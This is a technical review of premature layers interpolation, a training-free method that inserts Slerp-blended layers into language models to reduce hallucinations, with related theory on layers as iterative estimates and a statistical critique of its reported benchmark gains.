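All of these methods reinterpret or reweight the layers' outputs without changing how the layers work. In *ART*, Luo, Quan and colleagues (2026) change the shallow layers themselves. They found that these layers tend to spread their attention evenly over the whole text, and made them attend to nearby tokens instead. They report fewer hallucinations in several model families without any training, which suggests that some errors begin well before the layers where predictions become readable.

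## How premature layers interpolation builds and inserts a layer

Unlike DoLa and its successors, PLI adds computation to the model. Chen and colleagues make each new layer from the two layers it sits between, so the method needs no training.

### The procedure

Suppose the new layer is to go between layers 24 and 25 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each layer of this model has about 218 million weights. Nearly all of them sit in seven matrices, four for attention (query, key, value and output) and three for the MLP (gate, up and down). The rest are two short lists of normalisation weights. PLI works as follows:

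1. Choose a position $l$, here 24.
2. Flatten the weights of layers $l$ and $l+1$, which means writing each layer's numbers out as a long vector. Call the vectors $w_l$ and $w_{l+1}$.
3. Blend the two vectors, number by number, with a ratio $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. A ratio of 0 gives a copy of layer $l$, and a ratio of 1 gives a copy of layer $l+1$.
4. Cut the blended vector back into matrices of the original shapes.
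5. Insert the resulting layer between the two originals and run the longer model.

The new layer adds its own residual update, $r_{\text{new}}$, to the hidden state that leaves layer 24. Layer 25 then receives

$$h' = h_{24} + r_{\text{new}}(h_{24})$$

instead of $h_{24}$. A second insertion at position 28 brings the stack to 34 layers, so that the original layer 26 becomes the 27th and the original layer 30 becomes the 32nd. The original weights stay as they were, but layers 25 to 32 now work on hidden states slightly different from those they met in training.

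### Slerp and linear interpolation

The simplest blend is linear interpolation:

$$w_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,w_l + \alpha\,w_{l+1}.$$

Linear interpolation has the drawback of shortening vectors. If two vectors of length 1 are at right angles, their average has a length of about 0.71, because the straight line between two points on a sphere passes through the inside. Shorter weight vectors make a layer's outputs smaller, and the effect compounds when a signal passes through several matrices in a row.

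Slerp (spherical linear interpolation) follows the surface of the sphere instead. For vectors of length 1,

$$w_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sin((1-\alpha)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,w_l + \frac{\sin(\alpha\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,w_{l+1}, \qquad \theta = \arccos(w_l \cdot w_{l+1}),$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. The result also has length 1, and it lies at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the arc from $w_l$ to $w_{l+1}$. When $\theta$ is small, the sines are almost proportional to the angles, and Slerp gives nearly the same answer as the linear formula.

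Real weight matrices are much longer than 1. In *LESA*, a method for adding layers before further training, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025) report that average lengths in Llama-3-8B range from about 20 for the value matrices to 105 for the gate matrices. Chen and colleagues treat the weights as normalised vectors and do not describe how they restore the original scale. They presumably do, since a layer with weights of length 1 would add almost nothing to the hidden state. A common solution is to calculate $\theta$ from the normalised vectors and apply the two Slerp weights to the original ones.

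### How far the blend leans towards the upper layer

PLI sets the ratio by position, using a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1:

$$\alpha_l = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(l/N-c)}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of layers in the original model, $k$ controls how steep the curve is, and $c$ sets the relative depth at which the ratio reaches one half. Chen and colleagues use $k = 4$ and $c = 0.375$ for 32-layer models. At layer 24, $l/N$ is 0.75. Subtracting 0.375 and multiplying by 4 gives 1.5, so $\alpha = 1/(1+e^{-1.5})$, or about 0.82.

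The table gives the ratio for all seven positions that Chen and colleagues considered. Its last three columns assume that $w_l$ and $w_{l+1}$ are perpendicular and have equal length.

| Position $l$ | Ratio $\alpha$ | Slerp weight of layer $l$ | Slerp weight of layer $l+1$ | Length of the linear blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| 12 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
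| 16 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| 24 | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| 28 | 0.88 | 0.19 | 0.98 | 0.89 |

Chen and colleagues say the schedule gives more weight to the lower layer in the bottom half of the stack, equal weight to both layers near the middle, and more weight to the upper layer after that. With their settings, the weights are equal at layer 12, and at layer 16 the upper layer already has more weight.

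At position 24, the new layer is 0.28 times layer 24 plus 0.96 times layer 25. It is close to a second copy of layer 25, with a cosine similarity of 0.96 between their weight vectors. This doesn't depend much on the assumed angle $\theta$, because slerp leaves only a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the arc, or $0.18\,\theta$, between the new layer and layer 25. For any angle up to 90 degrees, the new layer is within about 16 degrees of layer 25, and the one at position 28 is within about 11 degrees of layer 29. At these two positions, PLI comes close to running layers 25 and 29 twice, a much simpler change that other researchers have tested directly.

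### Where the new layers go

Positions 24 and 28 are the defaults for the unmodified model and for methods that work within a single model, such as DoLa. Chen and colleagues add position 8 when they combine PLI with ICD, which contrasts a model's predictions with those of a version of the model deliberately made less factual. The layer at position 8 is a more even mixture, with weights of 0.83 and 0.56 at 90 degrees.

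They insert six new layers into the 80-layer Llama-2-70B-Chat, mainly between layers 50 and 80. They advise adjusting $k$ and $c$ for larger models but don't give the values they used. The reason isn't obvious, because the formula depends only on relative depth, so layer 60 of 80 gets the same ratio as layer 24 of 32.

Yang and colleagues provide some independent support for inserting layers near the output. They added 16 layers to Llama-3-8B, using a small neural network to generate the weights, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Without further training, perplexity rose from 5.20 to 6.35 when the new layers went between layers 15 and 31, and to 57.32 when they went between layers 1 and 17. New layers are evidently less disruptive near the output, but this doesn't show that they make the model more factual.

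### The alignment objection

PLI combines each weight in one layer with the weight in the same place in the next layer. This makes sense only if weights in the same place have the same function in both layers, and there is no reason to expect that for most weights.

The MLP in each layer of Llama-3-8B computes 14,336 intermediate values, called hidden units. Each unit has some weights that determine what it responds to in the hidden state and others that determine what it adds back. The order of the units is arbitrary, as Lamaakal (2026), in *Motion-Compensated Weight Compression*, explains. Let $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ be the matrices before and after the units, $\phi$ a function that acts on each unit separately, and $P$ a matrix that reorders the units. Then

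$$W_{\text{out}}P^{-1}\,\phi(P\,W_{\text{in}}\,x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\phi(W_{\text{in}}\,x).$$

Reordering the units changes the weights but not the output, provided that both matrices follow the new order. The same is true of attention heads. Unit 500 of layer 24 therefore need not learn the same job as unit 500 of layer 25. In *Optimal Transport Depth Up-Scaling*, Cao, Wang and Aletras (2025) object to averaging neighbouring layers because an average can merge units with different functions.

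In an invented example, two neighbouring layers have two hidden units each. In the lower layer, unit 1 responds to "Washington" and adds "Olympia", while unit 2 responds to "Oregon" and adds "Salem". The upper layer has the same two units in the opposite order. If the four directions are perpendicular and of length 1, the weight vectors of the two layers are at 90 degrees, although the layers compute the same function.

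Slerp then blends them with weights $a$ and $b$. Given "Washington", one blended unit responds with strength $a$ and the other with strength $b$, and each adds some of both capitals. Together they add "Olympia" with strength $a^2 + b^2$ and "Salem" with strength $2ab$. At position 24, these strengths are 1.00 for Olympia and 0.54 for Salem. At position 8, they are 1.00 and 0.93, so the layer's output is nearly the same for both states. Putting the units in the same order before blending would have removed the error.

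Slerp keeps the weight vector at the right length, but the layer's units can still be useless mixtures.

The objection has a limit, because residual connections keep the hidden state's coordinates in the same order through the whole model. *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (2024) describes this constraint as a difficulty for combining two separately trained models, since one reordering has to suit every layer. The constraint helps PLI because layers 24 and 25 read from and write to the same 4,096 coordinates, so only the units and heads inside each layer can be out of order.

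Cao and colleagues also object that copying a layer breaks the connection between neighbouring layers. This objection seems less convincing, because a copied layer keeps its own input and output weights matched and connects to its neighbours only through the shared hidden state.

### How similar neighbouring layers are

Chen and colleagues do not report the angles between the layers they blend. If the order of the units in neighbouring layers is unrelated, the angles should be close to 90 degrees, because two random directions in a space with millions of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular.

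Yang and colleagues' experiments offer indirect evidence for this. They trained their network to predict each layer of Llama-3-8B from the layers directly below and above it. Trained only to minimise squared error, the network produced matrices with 13–16% of the normal length, and they had to add a penalty to correct this. A predictor shrinks its guesses like this when its inputs contain little information about the target. But the network had only 30 sets of three layers to learn from, so it may have missed a pattern that a better network would find. When Yang and colleagues plotted the weights, they saw a gradual change from layer to layer in the gate matrices but not in the others.

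*DOCS* (Min and Wang, 2025) found that neighbouring layers often have similar weights, and that in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the MLP up matrices of layers 7 to 12 form a particularly similar cluster. This is compatible with the previous point, because the paper's index compares each unit with whichever unit in the other layer resembles it most. It would give the two layers in the invented example a very high score, although their weight vectors are at right angles. The result suggests that neighbouring layers contain some matching units, but not that those units occupy the same positions.

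Layers can also behave similarly without having similar weights. *Cross-layer Attention Sharing for Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024) reports that neighbouring layers distribute their attention over the text in almost the same way, although their query, key and value matrices capture different features.

### Aligning the units before blending

Researchers who merge models have a standard remedy, which is to match the units first. Verma, Murray and Duh (2025), in *Merging Feed-Forward Sublayers for Compressed Transformers*, applied it to layers of the same model. They ran about 10,000 tokens of sample data through the model and measured how strongly each hidden unit in one MLP correlated with each unit in another. They then looked for the one-to-one matching $\pi$ with the highest total correlation,

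$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_j C(j, \pi(j)),$$

where $C(j,k)$ is the correlation between unit $j$ of the first MLP and unit $k$ of the second. After reordering the units, they averaged the MLPs and used the average in place of all of them.

They tested this on GPT-2 Large, an image classifier and a translation model. Averaging MLPs consistently worked better with alignment than without it, and the gap grew as they merged more MLPs. With a third of its MLPs removed, the image classifier lost only about one percentage point of accuracy. These results show that alignment matters when blending layers of a single model, but they were all measured after fine-tuning, which PLI omits.

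Cao and colleagues use optimal transport, a softer form of matching that can spread one unit over several similar ones. They added 16 layers to Llama-3.1-8B, trained the new layers on 1.5 billion tokens and compared several starting points. The scores are averages over seven benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. For the last column, they set the new layers' output matrices to zero, so these layers initially add nothing to the hidden state.

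| Starting weights of the new layers | Output matrices as built | Output matrices set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Average of aligned neighbours | – | 68.84 |
| Average of unaligned neighbours | 68.44 | 68.62 |
| Copy of the layer below | 68.59 | 68.82 |
| Random | 67.11 | 68.43 |

Alignment gained 0.22 points over an unaligned average with the same zeroed outputs, and only 0.02 over a copy. Random weights came within half a point, so training had removed most of the difference between the starting points. We can infer little about PLI from these results, because PLI has no later training to repair a bad blend. A more relevant test would align the units of layers 24 and 25, insert the blend without training, and compare it with PLI's unaligned version and with a plain copy. The difference would probably be modest at the default positions, because the upper layer dominates the blend there, but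 it could be much larger at position 8.

### Adding layers and then training them

Other methods had already blended neighbouring layers when Chen and colleagues proposed PLI. *STEP* (2025) sets new layers to the plain average of their neighbours, and *DLO* (2024) offers Slerp as one of several ways to initialise them. Both methods use the blend only as a starting point for training.

The same is true of two better-known ways to lengthen a model. SOLAR introduced one of them, depth up-scaling, which Yang and colleagues describe as joining the first 24 layers of a 32-layer model to its last 24. The resulting 48-layer model contains layers 9 to 24 twice, and all its layers are then trained further.

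LLaMA Pro uses block expansion, which inserts copies of selected layers at intervals through the stack. It sets the output matrices of each copy's attention and MLP to zero, so the copy's residual update is zero and the longer model initially behaves exactly like the original. Training then updates only the new layers. PLI doesn't train its inserted layers, so they have to change the model's output immediately to have any effect.

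Cao and colleagues measured perplexity after each kind of expansion, before any training. For Llama-3.1-8B, it stayed at 7.33 with LLaMA Pro's method and rose to 9.01 with SOLAR's. Training the expanded models on 1.5 billion tokens with four GPUs took about 15 hours for LLaMA Pro and 23 hours for SOLAR.

*Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) shows more clearly what the added layers do before training. It describes how the Korean telecoms company KT expanded its own model from 32 to 48 layers by depth up-scaling. KT copied layers from the middle of the stack, where each layer changes the direction of the hidden state very little. The table shows the model's scores on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), KMMLU (its Korean counterpart) and GSM8K.

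| Version | MMLU | KMMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 layers | 51.94 | 29.36 | 14.48 |
| 48 layers, no further training | 52.05 | 29.60 | 12.89 |
| 48 layers, after 100 billion tokens | 62.61 | 47.67 | 49.20 |

Adding sixteen layers to KT's model left its two knowledge scores almost unchanged and slightly lowered its arithmetic score. The large gains came only after training, and the new data probably contributed as much as the new layers, since KT selected it partly to strengthen Korean, science and mathematics. PLI adds far fewer layers and chooses their positions to improve factual accuracy, but it stops before training, the stage at which KT's model had gained almost nothing.

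## The theoretical case for extra layers

Adding 16 untrained layers to KT's model left its knowledge about the same, so it isn't obvious why one or two blended layers should make a model more factual. The argument for PLI is that all the layers gradually improve the same estimate, so a longer stack should end with a better one. Chen and colleagues describe each layer as refining the previous representation "toward greater semantic and factual coherence". There is decent evidence that layers refine, at least in image classifiers, but the inference that adding layers will therefore improve answers is much weaker.

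### Layers as successive estimates

The idea comes from research on residual networks, image classifiers whose layers add to their input as transformer layers do. In *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) argued that the traditional view of deep learning, in which each layer builds a new and more abstract description of the input, poorly fits residual networks. Other researchers had removed single layers from trained residual networks and usually lost little accuracy. When they removed single layers from a 15-layer network without residual connections, its error on a ten-class task rose to about 90%, the level of guessing.

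Greff and colleagues proposed that a group of neighbouring layers estimates a single set of features. The first layer makes a rough estimate and the others reduce its error. If $A$ is the value that a feature is converging towards and $a_k$ is its value after layer $k$, the theory requires

$$\mathbb{E}[a_k - A] = 0,$$

so the early estimates are noisy but right on average. The researchers checked this on 5,000 images with a 50-layer network whose layers form four groups. In the first three groups, the average error was close to zero and its spread shrank from layer to layer. The last group seemed to underestimate its features.

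In this theory, $A$ is the value the network is approaching, whether or not it is correct, so a network could refine a false answer as smoothly as a true one. The theory also applies only within a group of layers. In image networks, the groups are easy to identify because the size of the hidden state changes between them. In Llama-3-8B, every hidden state has 4,096 numbers, so no change in size marks where one group ends and the next begins.

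Adding small corrections may not be enough for language either. In a small language model, Greff and colleagues found that residual layers gave a perplexity of 91.3, barely better than 92.6 for plain layers. Layers that could also erase parts of their input lowered this to about 79. The researchers suggest that the network has to replace some features of a word, depending on what else it has detected.

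Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, connected refinement to the training objective. Let $\mathcal{L}(h)$ be the loss, the penalty for a bad prediction, that results from a hidden state $h$. For a small residual update $r$,

$$\mathcal{L}(h + r) \approx \mathcal{L}(h) + r \cdot \nabla\mathcal{L}(h).$$

Training lowers the loss, so it favours updates that make the last term negative. Each layer then acts like a step of gradient descent, moving the hidden state in a direction that reduces the loss. The researchers measured these updates in image classifiers. The average update pointed towards lower loss in every block of layers, most clearly in the higher blocks. The lower blocks did more to build the representation. In two of the four designs tested, the first few blocks changed the hidden state by up to twice its length, and removing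 them ruined accuracy. Removing most of the higher blocks made little difference.

This supports PLI's choice of positions near the output. But a language model's training loss falls as the model gets better at predicting the next token of the training text, so "downhill" means towards what people tend to write, which may be a popular misconception on a TruthfulQA question.

Jastrzębski and colleagues also tested extra steps by running the last block of a trained 110-layer classifier 20 more times. The hidden states exploded unless the researchers scaled down the block's output. With scaling, training loss fell from 0.0012 to 0.0010 and test loss rose, but test accuracy still improved slightly. On the roughly 51 test images where the network was almost undecided, the extra steps raised accuracy from 43% to 53%, a gain of about five images. The higher test loss suggests that the network also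 became more confident in some of its errors.

### The analogy with diffusion models

Chen and colleagues compare language models with diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. A user can choose the number of steps, and more steps generally give a better image. A language model has a fixed number of layers, and PLI is meant to make that number adjustable too.

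Diffusion models can run with different numbers of steps because developers train them to predict the noise in images at many noise levels, with the level given as an input. If a user switches from 20 steps to 50, each step removes less noise, but the process still ends with a clean image because the network was trained on every noise level along the way.

Developers normally train a language model at only one depth. In training, layer 25 receives only the output of layer 24, and no input indicates whether there is an extra layer. A language model also has no counterpart to a diffusion model's noise level, which reaches zero when the image is finished. Nor does PLI make the other layers' steps smaller. In a diffusion model, this would be like keeping the usual 20 steps and adding another full-sized one in the middle, without correcting the noise level given to the later steps.

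The analogy works better for language models that learn to repeat their layers during training. Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *There Is No Free Loop*, note that models pretrained this way on 0.8 to 7.7 trillion tokens benefit from extra passes, within the range of depths used in training. When they added a loop to the finished model Qwen3-8B without further training, they found no significant gain. Language models can therefore have adjustable depth, but this seems to depend on training.

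### A layer as one Euler step

A more precise version of the argument treats a layer as an approximate solution to a differential equation. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, use it to justify loops, which run existing layers more than once in a single pass. (The first author is Lizhang Chen. Dingwei Chen led the work on PLI.)

A differential equation $\dot{x} = F(x)$ gives the rate at which $x$ changes. Euler's method follows the solution in short straight steps, $x + hF(x)$, where $h$ is the step size. Smaller steps generally stay closer to the exact curve. Now let $g$ be a layer or a block of layers, and let $F(x) = g(x) - x$ be its residual update. Then

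$$g(x) = x + F(x),$$

which is an Euler step of size 1. On this view, the layer's output approximates the exact solution at time 1.

Plain repetition applies the full update $K$ times:

$$x_{k+1} = g(x_k) = x_k + F(x_k).$$

This covers $K$ units of time instead of one, so it goes too far. A damped loop also runs the layers $K$ times, but it takes only a fraction $1/K$ of each update:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \tfrac{1}{K}F(x_k) = \left(1-\tfrac1K\right)x_k + \tfrac1K\,g(x_k).$$

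It ends at time 1, like the original layer. Lizhang Chen and colleagues argue that it improves on the original step because it comes closer to the exact solution.

A layer can be written as an Euler step because any function's output equals its input plus some change. The formula would hold even for a layer with random weights, so it can't show that the exact solution is useful to the model.

### An example with one number

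Suppose that the hidden state is a single number, $x = 1$, and that the layer's update is $F(x) = -0.5x$.

| Method | Calculation | Result | Distance from exact solution | Distance from original output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One full step (the original layer) | 1 − 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.107 | 0 |
| Plain repetition, two full steps | 0.5 − 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.357 | 0.25 |
| Damped loop, two half-steps | 0.75 − 0.1875 | 0.5625 | 0.044 | 0.0625 |
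| Exact solution | $e^{-0.5}$ | 0.607 | 0 | 0.107 |

Two half-steps get closer to 0.607 than one full step does. But training adjusted all the layers together until 0.5 led to good predictions, and 0.607 played no part in it. Finer integration moves the state away from the value the later layers were trained on, so it may not help and could do harm.

The damped loop lands closer than plain repetition to both targets, so its advantage doesn't show which target matters. More accurate ways of solving the equation test this better. The midpoint method, for example, takes a full step using the update calculated halfway along. It gives 0.625, which is closer to the exact solution than the damped loop's result but twice as far from 0.5. If the exact solution were the right target, such methods should do better than the damped loop. Lizhang Chen and colleagues tried the midpoint method and two similar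 ones on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and all three did worse. They conclude that the looped block "is not a smooth ODE", meaning it doesn't behave like a smooth differential equation.

Their recommended method also mixes the original output back in:

$$\beta\,g(x_0) + (1-\beta)\,x_K.$$

With $\beta = 0.5$ and two half-steps, the example gives 0.531 instead of 0.5625. This adjustment makes sense if the result should stay near the original output, but it works against the stated goal of a more accurate solution.

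### The toy network

Lizhang Chen and colleagues illustrate their argument with a tiny network that turns four input numbers into a hidden state of two numbers, passes that state through three residual layers and produces an output. They trained the whole network to predict pairs of numbers, then looped the three layers without further training. The table shows the mean squared error on test data.

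| Version | $K = 2$ | $K = 8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Damped loop | 0.36 | 1.04 |
| Plain repetition | 2.88 | 335 |

The researchers stress that damping reduces the error of plain repetition about 8-fold for two passes and 320-fold for eight. However, both methods do worse than the unmodified network, which has an error of only 0.015. The error is 24 times as large with two damped steps and larger still with eight, although eight steps should follow the differential equation more closely. The later layers evidently need input close to what they were trained on.

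A large language model may tolerate extra layers better than the toy network, because its hidden state has thousands of dimensions and its middle layers are partly redundant. Damped loops brought small gains on some benchmarks. The toy network shows only that the differential-equation argument doesn't guarantee a gain.

### Networks that tolerate a change of depth

Whether finer steps are safe depends on how the network was trained. In *When are Neural ODE Solutions Proper ODEs?*, Ott, Hennig and colleagues (2020) trained networks designed as differential equations on two artificial datasets and two image datasets, using various step sizes, and then tested them with other step sizes. Networks trained with large steps lost accuracy sharply when tested with finer ones, because their weights had adapted to the original step size. When the training step was below a critical size, which differed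 between datasets, finer steps made no clear difference.

Ordinary residual networks lack this tolerance. In *Continuous-in-Depth Neural Networks* (2020), Queiruga, Erichson and colleagues call the connection between these networks and differential equations "superficial at best" and note that a 100-layer network can't easily become a 101-layer one. They built networks whose depth could change after training with little or no loss of accuracy, but only by training them with more accurate integration methods from the start.

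PLI also requires a blend of two neighbouring layers to do a job somewhere between theirs, a requirement that damped loops avoid by reusing existing layers. *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* (Sander, Ablin and Peyré, 2022) gives an example where blending fails. In a network of $N$ layers that starts from 0, each layer has a single weight $\theta$ and adds $\theta^2/N$ to the state. If the weights alternate between +1 and −1, every layer adds $1/N$ and the output is 1. The continuous version of the network fills the gaps between layers with linear blends of the neighbouring weights. Halfway between +1 and −1, the weight is 0 and the blended layer adds nothing. Averaged over all the blends, $\theta^2$ is only 1/3, so the output is 1/3 instead of 1. Blending can fail in a similar way when two layers do the same job but store their hidden units in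 a different order.

Sander and colleagues also prove that, in general, the gap between such a network and its differential equation is at most proportional to $C_N/N$, where $C_N$ depends partly on how fast the layers change with depth. If neighbouring layers are unrelated, $C_N$ usually grows as fast as $N$, and adding depth doesn't close the gap. But they found that in simplified networks with linear layers and a small initial loss, neighbouring layers whose weights start close together stay close throughout training. Language models usually start with independent random weights in each layer, so this result doesn't guarantee that their neighbouring layers can be blended.

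### What the theory implies for PLI

PLI's inserted layer adds its full update, and the layers around it keep theirs. In terms of the differential equation, this resembles repeating a layer more than integrating in finer steps. Suppose layers 24 and 25 have identical weights and each adds $-0.5x$, so the layer blended from them does too. Starting from 1, the original two layers give 0.25, while PLI's three layers give 0.125, which is further from the exact solution of 0.368. Finer integration would divide the same two units of time among three layers, each adding two-thirds of its update, and would give 0.296, which is closer to the exact solution.

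Earlier work on inserting layers took the step size into account. *Multi-level Residual Networks from Dynamical Systems View* (2017) copies the weights of neighbouring blocks into the new blocks. In one set of experiments, it also multiplies every block's update by an explicit step size to check that the underlying equation stays the same at different depths.

The better theoretical argument for PLI is therefore that it extrapolates. Like decoding methods that extend trends past the last layer, it helps only if the model is already moving towards the right answer.

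On this account, an extra layer near the output should mostly affect questions on which two answers are almost tied. An early insertion should do more harm, because many later layers depend on the representation that the early layers build. Dingwei Chen and colleagues found that early insertions lowered TruthfulQA scores while late ones raised them. Almost any disturbance to the early layers would lower scores, so the gain from late insertions is more informative, if it is reliable.

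Theory can't predict whether the blended layer's update points towards the true answer on questions the model would otherwise get wrong, because that depends on what the two neighbouring layers have learned. An experiment could test this by multiplying the update by a factor $s$, starting from 0, where the model is unchanged, and measuring accuracy as $s$ increases. Updates of the same size in random directions would serve as a control. If they raised accuracy just as much, refinement could not explain the gain.

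## Benchmark results for interpolated layers and how much they show

Chen and colleagues tested PLI on the four benchmarks introduced earlier, mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-2-7B-Chat. All three models have 32 layers, and by default PLI adds one after layer 24 and another after layer 28. PLI raised each model's MC1 score by less than one point, which could easily be noise on a benchmark of 817 questions. Some of the other reported figures are hard to reconcile with the method as described.

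### Scores with and without PLI

The table shows each score for the unmodified model and for the same model with PLI.

| Benchmark | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, MC1 | 43.13 → 43.90 | 55.26 → 56.00 | 37.00 → 37.62 |
| TruthfulQA, MC2 | 61.26 → 61.63 | 72.08 → 72.36 | 54.65 → 54.99 |
| TruthfulQA, MC3 | 33.89 → 34.21 | 44.33 → 45.71 | 27.82 → 28.32 |
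| FACTOR, news | 70.44 → 70.11 | 74.50 → 75.20 | 64.71 → 64.45 |
| FACTOR, Wikipedia | 59.15 → 59.62 | 60.38 → 59.63 | 56.61 → 56.90 |
| FACTOR, expert | 63.78 → 64.22 | 65.51 → 66.12 | 64.85 → 65.33 |
| StrategyQA | 72.67 → 72.41 | 67.87 → 67.55 | 63.67 → 64.03 |
| GSM8K | 75.78 → 76.29 | 43.09 → 43.54 | 21.64 → 21.96 |

The TruthfulQA and GSM8K scores rose on every model, while the StrategyQA score fell on two of the three. On FACTOR, the news score fell on both Llama models and the Wikipedia score fell on Mistral, although Chen and colleagues describe the FACTOR improvements as consistent, particularly on news and Wikipedia. These declines matter because FACTOR tests factual accuracy more directly than TruthfulQA does. The FACTOR expert score rose on all three models, but the expert portion has only 236 examples, so each gain amounts to one or two examples.

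PLI also raised MC1 on larger models, from 37.62 to 38.80 on Llama-2-13B-Chat and from 38.79 to 39.52 on Llama-2-70B-Chat. The 13B baseline may be a copying error, because its MC1, MC2 and MC3 scores (37.62, 54.60 and 28.12) match those published earlier for the 7B model. The earlier 13B scores were 37.75, 55.67 and 28.16. Compared with those, PLI would gain 1.05 points on MC1 and lose 0.28 on MC2.

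In a separate comparison, MC1 rose on all eight models, by an average of 1.08 points and by as much as 1.48 on Mistral-7B-v0.1. This consistency is good evidence of a real effect. If PLI did nothing and the eight results were independent, the chance of all eight rising would be 1 in 256. But they aren't independent, because every model answered the same questions and several belong to the same family.

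The gain least likely to be noise is on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 difficult exam questions, where the standard error of one score is only about half a point. Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 30.32 to 32.54 and Mistral from 21.70 to 23.65. The result is surprising because the 16 copied layers in KT's model changed its score on the older MMLU by just 0.11 points before training. It would be a good result to replicate first.

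### Larger gains on top of other methods

Chen and colleagues also combined PLI with five existing methods: DoLa, ICD, ITI, SH2 and plain contrastive decoding. ITI shifts the outputs of selected attention heads in directions associated with true answers, and SH2 gives the model extra exposure to tokens that are hard for it to predict. Plain contrastive decoding compares a 13B model with a 7B one, so it was tested only on Llama-2. The table shows MC1 for each method without and with PLI.

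| Method | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITI | 43.39 → 43.76 | 55.12 → 56.20 | 37.01 → 37.63 |
| SH2 | 43.30 → 45.62 | 54.29 → 55.43 | 33.90 → 35.49 |
| DoLa | 42.96 → 45.60 | 52.19 → 54.35 | 32.97 → 34.79 |
| ICD | 61.76 → 63.35 | 62.62 → 65.56 | 45.09 → 46.69 |
| Contrastive decoding | – | – | 28.15 → 27.70 |

PLI raised DoLa's scores by 1.8 to 2.6 points, about three times its effect on the unmodified models. But DoLa had lowered the scores of Mistral and Llama-2 by more than PLI added, so both models still scored lower with DoLa and PLI together than with neither.

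The gain on DoLa may come mostly from a change in the read-outs it subtracts rather than from better recall. Inserting layers at positions 24 and 28 changes which read-outs are available, and if the candidate layers keep their old numbers, some of those numbers now refer to different layers. On LLaMA-7B, always subtracting layer 30 produced a gain, which shows that DoLa is sensitive to which layer it subtracts. A useful control would shift DoLa's candidate layers by one or two places without inserting anything.

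### Six questions out of 817

The gain on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 0.77 points, corresponds to about six questions. The standard error of a score $p$ on $n$ questions is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.431 \times 0.569}{817}} \approx 0.017,$$

or 1.7 points. This is roughly how much the score would vary if the benchmark's makers had written a different but equally good set of 817 questions. If the two versions of the model had each answered a separate set, the standard error of the difference between them would be about 2.4 points.

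Both versions answered the same questions, however, so a paired test, which compares them question by question, can be more precise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired standard error is usually close to the standard error of one model's score, which would be 1.7 points here. A model and its PLI version share nearly all their weights, so they probably agree more often than a typical pair, and the paired standard error here could be much smaller.

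How much a net gain of six correct answers shows depends on how many answers PLI changed in each direction. The table lists several combinations that give this gain, each with its p-value from an exact sign test. The p-value is the probability of an imbalance at least this large, in either direction, if each change were equally likely to help or harm.

| Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | p-value |
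|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 13 | 7 | 0.26 |
| 23 | 17 | 0.43 |

The gain is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level only if PLI corrected six answers and made no correct answers wrong. Chen and colleagues don't report these counts. If PLI changed whether the model answered correctly on 5% of questions, a benchmark would need about 6,600 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.77 points.

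Paired tests often fail to detect small gaps on other benchmarks too. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, on four tasks. Seven of the comparisons had gaps of two points or less. Four statistical tests all failed to find a difference in six of these and disagreed about the seventh. The models were developed or tuned separately, so a test of PLI might detect small gaps somewhat better.

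### The five repeated runs

Chen and colleagues do offer a significance test. They ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct five more times on TruthfulQA, with and without PLI, and report these means and p-values:

| Method | Score | Without PLI | With PLI | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | MC1 | 43.31 ± 0.42 | 44.12 ± 0.47 | 0.018 |
| Unmodified model | MC2 | 61.48 ± 0.56 | 61.92 ± 0.51 | 0.043 |
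| DoLa | MC1 | 42.83 ± 0.49 | 45.83 ± 0.53 | 0.0007 |
| ICD | MC1 | 62.04 ± 0.53 | 63.65 ± 0.52 | 0.011 |
| ICD | MC2 | 79.49 ± 0.62 | 79.08 ± 0.59 | 0.046 |

The last row is a significant fall, although Chen and colleagues describe the improvements as basically significant throughout.

The paper doesn't report what varied between the runs. This is a serious omission because scoring MC1 involves no random sampling, so repeating the test should give the same score apart from tiny rounding differences. Yet the unmodified model's MC1 score varied by 0.42 points, or about three questions. The runs may have used different prompts, in which case the result would at least show that the gain persists when the prompt changes.

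The runs presumably all used the same questions, whatever else varied. Wang warns that repeated runs on one set of questions cannot measure the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. The p-values therefore apply only to whether PLI helps on these 817 questions.

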